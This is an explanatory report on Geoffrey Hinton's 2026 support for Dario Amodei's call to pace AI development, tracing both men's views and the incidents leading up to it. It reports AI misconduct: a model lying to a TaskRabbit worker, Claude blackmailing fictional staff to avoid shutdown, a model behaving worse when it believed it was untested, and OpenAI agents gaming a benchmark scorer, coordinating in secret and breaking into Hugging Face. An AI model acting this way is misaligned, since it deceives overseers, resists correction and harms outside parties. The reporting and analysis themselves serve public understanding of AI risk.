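# Geoffrey Hinton's backing of Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development, September 2026

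## Who Hinton and Amodei are, and what was said

On 14 September 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told Radio National Breakfast, a programme on the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was sensible to ask AI companies to slow down. Amodei had made the request in an essay two days earlier. Hinton added two claims of his own, as Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*: nobody knows whether people can keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves, and the experts who put odds on disaster are guessing. The unrelated American network ABC also covered the essay, in ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

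### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton, a Londoner born in 1947, studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 1978. Most AI researchers of that period wanted machines to reason by manipulating symbols under rules that people wrote. Hinton's doctoral supervisor preferred that approach, but Hinton worked on neural networks, which are large numbers of simple units, loosely imitating brain cells, with connections of varying strength between them. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, remembers him as an obscure scientist whose method was outside the mainstream.

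A neural network's behaviour depends on the strengths of its connections, called weights. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, puts the sum through a simple function and passes the answer on. An untrained network has more or less random weights and produces nonsense. Backpropagation is the standard way of correcting it. The training program measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, then works backwards from the last layer of units to the first, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. It adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised the method with a 1986 paper, but they did not originate it. Hinton has credited Rumelhart with the basic idea, and the underlying mathematics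 goes back at least to 1970.

Hinton won recognition late in his career. In 2012 he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won a leading image-recognition contest with a neural network, and the following year Google bought their small company for $44 million. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. Newspapers usually call him "the godfather of AI".

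His specialism bears directly on whether AI can be controlled. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns language by getting better at predicting the next word in huge quantities of text, rather than from a dictionary or grammar that someone has programmed in. As Wright points out, this makes it hard for people to understand what is going on inside the network, and so to predict how it will behave. Even an engineer who can see every weight may be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

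Hinton left Google, where he was a vice president and engineering fellow, in May 2023. He wanted to discuss safety without worrying about the effect on Google's business, and Fortune (2023) quoted his explanation: "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." Brown noted in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton also mentioned his age, 75, and a change of mind. He had long thought computer models were less powerful than the human brain, but by 2023 he thought they might have an advantage, because many copies of one model can run at once and immediately share what each learns. A person who learns quantum mechanics has to teach it to others slowly. Hinton also said that Google had done nothing wrong in developing AI.

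### Dario Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei is a generation younger. He was born in San Francisco in 1983 and came to AI from physics, with a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton. He worked at Baidu and Google before joining OpenAI in 2016, where he rose to vice president of research. He led one team there on AI safety and another on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers add data and computing power. He also helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. In 2020 he and his sister Daniela left after a dispute with OpenAI's leadership, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders.

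Anthropic's founders made commercial success part of their safety plan. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build powerful AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic would therefore try to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed in the market, so that rivals would have to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". It only works if Anthropic stays among the leaders, which costs a great deal of money.

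Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, just under ten weeks after the essay. It was worth $1.5 trillion when trading began, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day 17% above the offer price, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Yet Anthropic had not made a net profit and had committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure, Kennedy (2026) noted in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. One estimate that month put Amodei's fortune at $21.6 billion.

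These figures can support two opposite readings of his call. A company with bills that large needs customers to keep paying for better models, so a chief executive who asks for slower progress seems to be arguing against his own interest. That reading is strongest if Anthropic slows down alone, which Amodei did not offer to do. He unilaterally let outside safety assessors work inside the company, but limits on speed were to come from agreement among companies, with help from governments. He wrote that developers could then do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company loses little from a limit that also binds its competitors, and it might gain if the limit hampers those trying to catch up. Amodei acknowledges in the essay that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning the use of regulation for a company's own benefit. His reasons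 for wanting a slowdown could be sound whatever his motives, but the accusation makes the opinion of somebody outside the industry more useful.

### The terms of the argument

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when Hinton left Google, but by 2026 it had long since stopped being one.

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, to reach a goal. Wright describes an early case from 2023. Researchers assigned a model to recruit people through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring casual help, to solve CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. One person grew suspicious and asked whether it was a robot. The model wrote back that it had a vision impairment, and the person solved the puzzle.

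That exchange is also a small example of misalignment, the failure to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and society intend. People set the goal and the model achieved it, but on Wright's reading the model came up with the lie by itself, as a step towards that goal. Developers who want an honest assistant must therefore control how the model carries out a task, as well as specify the task correctly.

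Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. For example, a company might order one of its agents to stop, then discover that the agent has already copied itself onto computers that the company doesn't own and can't reach. In May 2023, Hinton gave an argument for why a system might do this without any malice towards people. Agents that pursue large goals will set themselves smaller ones along the way, and, in words that Brown quotes, "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because it helps with almost any other goal. An agent also can't finish its work if somebody switches it off. This argument about incentives doesn't by itself establish that any particular model will act on them, or that it would succeed if it tried.

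Success would depend on ability, which is why superintelligence matters here. The term means AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system that was better than the best chemists, programmers, lawyers and negotiators at their own jobs would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can do nothing else. Hinton particularly worries about a superintelligent system's ability to persuade people. He said in 2023 that even with no direct access to machinery, it could get people to pull the levers for it. No such system existed when Kennedy interviewed him in November 2026.

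Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI, which speeds up further progress. For instance, a model might write much of the software for training its successor, and the successor, being a better programmer, would do the same job faster for the next model. Some people use the term more strictly than others, which can make them seem to disagree about facts. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He was counting the partial form, in which people still direct the work. Kennedy reported in November that Hinton thought it was close, but she was describing systems that develop the next version of themselves with no human intervention.

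The last distinction is between pausing and pacing. A pause halts the training of more capable models for some period. An open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months on the most powerful systems, and Brown reported that more than 27,000 people had signed it by early May. Pacing is Amodei's term for limiting how fast capabilities grow, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. A company that had just finished one model would have to wait until a pause ended to train the next. Under pacing it could start training, but it would have to leave adequate time for aligning and safeguarding the new model, and let outside evaluators confirm that it had done so. A pause is cruder and probably easier to check, since a company is either training a larger model or it isn't. Pacing leaves room for the research that Amodei wants to do on current models, but somebody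 has to judge how much time is adequate.

### What Hinton's support can add

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, agreed with Amodei before Hinton did. CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026) reported their agreement on 13 September. Both men have a stake in the terms of any slowdown, as does Amodei. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, holds no post at an AI company. He left his job at Google partly so that he could speak without a conflict of interest.

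In the November interview, Hinton told Kennedy that it was good that Anthropic warned of the dangers, but he was unconvinced by its case for pressing on in case China gets there first. In September he supported Amodei's call to slow AI development, which does not imply approval of the company.

Hinton's expertise also gives his statements weight, though more when he describes what is known than when he makes forecasts. He has spent about half a century on how neural networks learn. When he says that nobody knows how to keep a smarter system under control, he is describing the state of knowledge in and around his own field, and he would probably have heard of a solution. One convincing method would also be enough to refute the claim. His forecasts are less certain. He used to think that AI with general, human-like abilities was 30 to 50 years away or more, but in March 2023 he said that it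 might be fewer than 20. Wright doubts that even Hinton saw in 1983 where his approach would lead. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," Hinton says in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*.

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and once worked in his research group, has argued that AI researchers understand the models they build well enough that people need not fear large, harmful surprises. Wright, who regards the two men as roughly equal in stature, finds this hard to reconcile with recent history. For example, language models' ability to write computer code first appeared as a by-product of training, and engineers developed it deliberately only afterwards. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, so Hinton is the more independent of the two. Hinton's independence is a reason to listen to him carefully, but it doesn't show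 whether people will be able to control a superintelligence. That depends on how such systems behave and what methods of control researchers can find.

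## 2023 to May 2026: why neither man backed a pause

### The open letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, responded to the race it saw developing with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The six-month pause it proposed was fairly narrow. All AI labs would stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, in a way that outsiders could verify, but research on existing systems could continue. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

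The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols. Outside experts would audit the protocols, and any system that complied would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, policymakers would set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make developers liable for harm. To show that societies can hold back a technology, the signatories cited human cloning and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. They also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that the most advanced labs might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The signatories replied that that point had come. The limit OpenAI described is closer to what Amodei now calls pacing than to a pause.

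The first 1,100 or so signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, according to Fortune (2023). Yoshua Bengio came first on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories. The total number of signatures eventually reached 31,810.

No leading lab announced a pause. Musk launched xAI in July, before the six months were up. Daniel (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* that President Biden and Vice President Harris met AI executives to discuss safety and possible regulation, and that a committee of EU lawmakers agreed that AI companies should have to disclose their use of copyrighted material. Both events came after the letter, but it's hard to say how much the letter influenced either, and copyright had not been among its concerns.

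### Hinton: nobody would stop

Hinton did not sign the open letter calling for a pause. He told CNN (2023) that if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't, and in the same week he called a pause "utterly unrealistic". He said stopping might be rational but thought it naive to expect it because, as MIT Sloan reported, he saw no way under capitalism to keep Google from competing with Microsoft. He also worried about cheating. That spring he said that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody could tell whether a company or a country was working on AI in secret. He wanted development to continue while safety received "comparable resources".

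He explained himself more fully in early 2024, at an event in Toronto held by the Vector Institute, an AI research organisation. "I don't think we're going to solve it by slowing down," he said, as quoted in IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*. He thought slowing down wasn't feasible because there was too much money in going fast, and that the main point was to work out how to make AI benevolent so that it would not take over. The regulation he most wanted was a ban on open-sourcing big models, meaning the release of their weights for anyone to download and retrain. He compared that to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain.

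Hinton cited OpenAI as evidence against the feasibility of a slowdown. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, but investors and most of the staff revolted, and he was back in charge within five days. In Hinton's view, people had tried to slow things down in an organisation whose structure entirely favoured safety, and profit had still taken priority.

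He drew too much from the episode. The board said it acted because Altman had not been candid with it, and did not mention speed. It was also one company's board acting alone, whereas the letter's signatories wanted all the labs to stop together, with governments stepping in if they refused. The board's defeat is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a law. China is a better argument, since no American law binds a Chinese lab. But the strength of that argument depends on how far behind the Chinese labs are, whether they can buy the chips they need, and whether inspectors could detect a large training run, all of which can change. The letter's precedents don't prove that a pause would work either, because the countries that gave up human cloning were not giving up an industry worth trillions of dollars.

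Hinton's other remark, that speed wasn't the main point, is easier to dispute. Working out how to make AI benevolent takes time, and slower progress in capabilities would provide some. A slowdown can't replace the research he wanted, but it could determine whether researchers finish that work before more capable AI arrives.

### Amodei: there was too little to learn

Looking back in September 2026, Amodei wrote that the question about a pause in 2023 was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He argued that models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation or cyberattacks. He compared slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

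Anthropic had already published a version of this reason two weeks before the letter, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company expected that many of the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems close to human level, and that researchers would struggle to make progress on them without access to such systems. Some safety techniques also needed large models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and a weak model can't do that well enough to be useful.

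Yet Anthropic also listed faults that researchers had already found by March 2023. Models were sometimes dishonest, they flattered users by agreeing with them, and some stated a desire for power. The company thought a few of these faults might be representative of what human-level AI would bring. In the same period, a model lied to a TaskRabbit worker about its eyesight, a small deception that researchers could have learned from.

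Anthropic's own research is the best evidence that studying these models was worthwhile. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei recounts his colleagues' efforts to work out what the numbers inside a neural network are doing. They began in 2021 with simple mechanisms, such as the ones language models use for copying text. But most individual neurons responded to many unrelated concepts, because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. The researchers then used a technique from signal processing to find combinations of neurons that each corresponded more cleanly to one idea. They found more than 30 million of these combinations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic released about a year after the pause letter. By strengthening one, they produced a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. All these findings came from models of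 roughly GPT-4's class or weaker, so another six months of studying such models would have been useful.

However, researchers could not have studied some behaviours in 2023. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, sometimes recognised during safety tests that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal state to make it believe it was not being tested, its behaviour got worse. This matters a great deal to anyone who relies on such tests, and it can be studied only in a model capable enough to recognise a test. The comparison with bacteria is therefore fair for the behaviours that worry Amodei most, but exaggerated for the rest.

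Amodei's objection that researchers could learn little during a pause also leaves out half of what the signatories wanted the time for. Training auditors, setting up a regulator and writing liability rules don't require a more capable model. Amodei could answer that rules written before anyone understands the danger tend to be bad, as he has argued elsewhere. That would add a second objection, about the quality of early regulation.

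Amodei's objection was bound to weaken, because each new generation of models gave researchers more to study. He could drop it later without conceding that he had been wrong in 2023. Better models don't resolve Hinton's objection, because that would take rivals who are willing to make an agreement and able to check that the others are keeping it.

### Hinton moves towards a conditional ban

Both men signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, two months after the pause letter. Its single sentence begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," and puts that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun did not. The statement proposes no measures, so a person could sign it and still oppose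 any pause. That helps to explain how the heads of three competing labs could all sign it.

Hinton went much further on 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) both name him as a signatory of a new statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. By the institute's later count, 134,015 people had signed. The institute mentioned researchers from Anthropic among them, but not Amodei.

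This demand is stronger than the 2023 letter's because the ban could last forever, whereas the letter's pause would have ended after six months regardless of what anyone had learned. It also shifts the burden of proof onto developers, who would have to convince most scientists before building, and Hinton and LeCun disagree so much that it's not obvious what a consensus would look like. But the demand is weaker in another way, because it applies only to superintelligence. A lab could comply and still train its next few models as fast as it liked, and the signatories did not specify how to tell when a model was getting too close to superintelligence.

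Hinton did not have to abandon what he had said in Toronto either. There he had called making AI benevolent the main point; now he wanted scientists to agree on how to control superintelligence before anyone built it. The two positions are harder to reconcile on feasibility, because the Chinese labs and the profits that he thought would defeat a pause would presumably work against a ban too. He may have become more hopeful by the time he signed, or he may have thought the demand worth making even if governments were unlikely to meet it.

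In April 2026 Hinton was still arguing more about the direction of AI development than its speed. He told a conference in Geneva by video link that opponents of regulation like to describe AI as an accelerator and regulation as a brake. "They want a very fast car with no steering wheel," he said, according to Digital Journal's *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026). The comparison works well against people who treat any rule as an attack on progress. It is less help in deciding how fast to develop AI, since a driver with a good steering wheel can still take a bend too quickly. Some regulation also slows development, because a company that must test a model before release has to wait for the results.

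Hinton also told the conference that there were very few examples of a far more intelligent thing letting a far less intelligent one have its freedom. Partly for this reason, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. He guessed that perhaps 1% of the work on AI went into making it safer, and called that crazy. In 2023 he had wanted comparable resources for safety as an alternative to a pause. If his guess was even roughly right, that alternative had proved about as unrealistic as the pause.

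### Amodei warns, but does not ask for a slowdown

Amodei had used nearly the same image a year before Hinton. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In those years he objected to a pause mostly because he thought it wasn't feasible, a reason his later account of 2023 leaves out. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a 2025 podcast, he said that stopping or pausing the technology was "just not possible". He argued that geopolitical adversaries would carry on, and that even his modest proposals had met opposition backed by trillions of dollars of capital.

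Amodei accepted that a company should sometimes hold back. In March 2023 Anthropic planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* turned this into a series of safety levels, with stricter security and safeguards for more dangerous models. The company said its aim was to make such models safe to use, not to prohibit them. Anthropic had also written that if safety turned out to be close to unsolvable, it might put its efforts into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". So the company had never ruled out a halt in principle, but it first wanted evidence that the safety problem was that hard.

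At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI might match human abilities within one or two years, and that he wished the world had the five to ten years Hassabis expected. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, Amodei replied, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript, that adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down. But if America stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out.

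A few days later, on 26 January, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings, but the warnings were severe. Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people appearing somewhere in about 2027, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. A national security adviser would have to ask whether they were hostile, whether terrorists or a dictator could use them, and what they would do to the economy even if they were peaceful. He reported that in laboratory experiments Claude had deceived Anthropic's staff and blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being shut down. He thought the danger was real and that AI might outdo people at essentially everything within a few years, though he did not think disaster was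 inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone.

The remedies he proposed were much milder. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports and transparency laws requiring the largest developers to disclose how they test and safeguard their models. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, others would build the same systems nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He could see no way to enforce a deal with those countries. The most he thought possible was a "slight moderation", in which democracies would gain a lead of a few years by denying chips to autocracies and use part of it to build more carefully. But he also wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected this approach, so by his own account even that was not yet possible.

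He left room for tougher measures later, if stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger emerged, with enough detail for lawmakers to write rules that might work. Waiting for that evidence is a sensible way to avoid bad laws, but it is an uncomfortable position for someone who thought powerful AI might be a year or two away, because legislation can easily take that long. He also warned in the essay that some flaws in training might become evident only when it was too late.

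### Their positions in May 2026

Hinton had agreed that governments should prioritise the risk of extinction from AI, that AI needed strict regulation, and that nobody should build superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public supported it. He did not ask for a general slowdown in frontier model development in any of these statements, and he had not taken back his view that one was infeasible.

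Amodei also accepted that AI might cause human extinction, and he supported compulsory transparency, export controls and using a lead over China to buy time for safety. He thought slower progress would be better for the world if others could be made to slow down too. But he did not support a ban on superintelligence, a general slowdown or a slowdown by Anthropic alone, and he was waiting for stronger evidence of imminent danger before calling for further measures.

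## June to early September 2026: the events that made slowing down a mainstream proposal

### June: the option to slow down

Amodei had been waiting for stronger evidence of danger, and some of it came from his own company. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, described how much of Claude's development the model was now doing. By May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

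The evidence that AI could decide what research to do was more mixed than the evidence that it could write code on request. Anthropic gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

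Anthropic also collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

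Clark and Favaro argued that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that alignment research and society could keep up, but they did not conclude that Anthropic should slow down. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another, which is difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. One lab could pause at once, but they thought this would do little except change which company was in front.

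This was still a considerable move for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable" in January. The company now proposed to research what would make slowing feasible. The condition matched a change Anthropic had made in February. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) describes how the company split its safety guidelines into two columns, one listing what it would unilaterally refuse to do and the other listing what it thought the whole industry should avoid but would not commit to avoiding alone.

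OpenAI published its position on 3 June, a day before Anthropic published its own, according to MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI wrote that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. It wanted democratic governments to set the rules. The two positions are compatible, since governments could use the checks that Anthropic wanted to develop. Within days, Semafor reported, Altman was calling for an international body that could slow frontier development "when needed". OpenAI had suggested something similar in 2023, modelled on the UN's nuclear watchdog.

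Neither company slowed down. The Star noted that both were releasing new models every four to six weeks and had just filed preliminary papers to sell shares, so the warnings came at a convenient time. Willison (2026) quoted a more specific complaint on 10 June from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argued that if Anthropic thought self-improvement should slow, it ought to stop its own staff from using its best model for AI research. Howard wanted self-improvement to go ahead in the open, but his point about consistency is still valid. Anthropic could have restricted that one use without pausing anything else, though it would have given up some of its lead.

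### July: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

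The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent gets software with a known security flaw and must break in through that flaw, then retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw did not allow a break-in.

Many of the agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another, and roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within about four hours they had found a way to produce the required proof for any task without doing it. But they believed the automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they tried to fool the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others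 risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and about 700 agents joined it. Early reports suggested that they were trying to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were guarding against, so the first cheat would have succeeded without the attack.

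The agents breached Hugging Face's live systems, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. They compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure as well, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. The total damage is harder to establish because OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded that question. OpenAI could also redact confidential material, but the investigators wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had so much material that they gave much of the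 analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

People who accepted these facts could still disagree about what they meant. On the milder interpretation, the agents were trying to pass a badly designed test in a poorly secured environment, so better tests and stronger barriers would largely solve the problem. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that most of their tampering was aimed at the scorer. On the more worrying interpretation, the main problem is that agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment and joined it anyway. Working together, they also achieved things that none could have managed alone. Researchers told Axios that better security would not be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

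The milder interpretation probably describes the agents' motives better, but it is not very reassuring. The model that lied to a TaskRabbit worker in 2023 was also just trying to finish a task. Three years later, hundreds of agents did something much more harmful for the same sort of reason, which can explain their behavior without a desire to escape human control.

OpenAI's safety policy pledges to pause development at a "critical" level of risk until the company has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident might have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm this. The company said the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had deactivated. According to Semafor, Altman told a podcast that this was the first security incident he had felt "very viscerally", and OpenAI stopped training that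 model.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

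Reported signature counts differ because people kept signing after the launch. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 on the first day. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave 1,224 a day later, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

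The signatories were a small minority of each company's workforce. One estimate quoted by thezvi, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, is that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. But several were senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, and Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a different view from his chief scientist. He argued in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", and was surprised by so much talk of doom.

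The signatories also disagreed with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the wording hid such differences. "Emerging risks", for example, could mean agents that break out of tests or machines that replace humanity. thezvi agreed that the vagueness was deliberate, and defended it as necessary to get so many people to sign. A signature is therefore evidence only of support for preparing to slow down.

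The request came after Washington had already shown that it could hold models back. That summer, the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures restricted who could use finished models, but the signatories were worried about automated research, which a company can do internally without releasing anything.

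### Anthropic's own incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. PBS reported that Anthropic and OpenAI paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

The circumstances differed from those at OpenAI. Testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. An attack on a real company is at least partly excusable if the model carried it out because it had been told the company was fictional.

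Anthropic rejected that excuse in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (September 2026). It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, which do not include a separate one that British government testers reported. The finding about concealment helps Anthropic, so it is harder to trust than the judgement of misalignment, which the company had good reason to avoid by blaming only the configuration mistake.

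Politicians joined in with an open letter dated 4 September, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published. It came from the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. They described the models' behaviour as a "warning shot" and wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They went further than the employees, who had asked Washington to prepare the tools, by calling on the labs themselves to work together.

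### The week of 7 September

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a blog post on Sunday 6 September that a race towards self-improving AI was risky. He favoured voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules that might make every company do so, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Two days later, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

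Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that same Tuesday, though Nolan puts his announcement on the Monday. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post on X. He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though not fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out. He also thought private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

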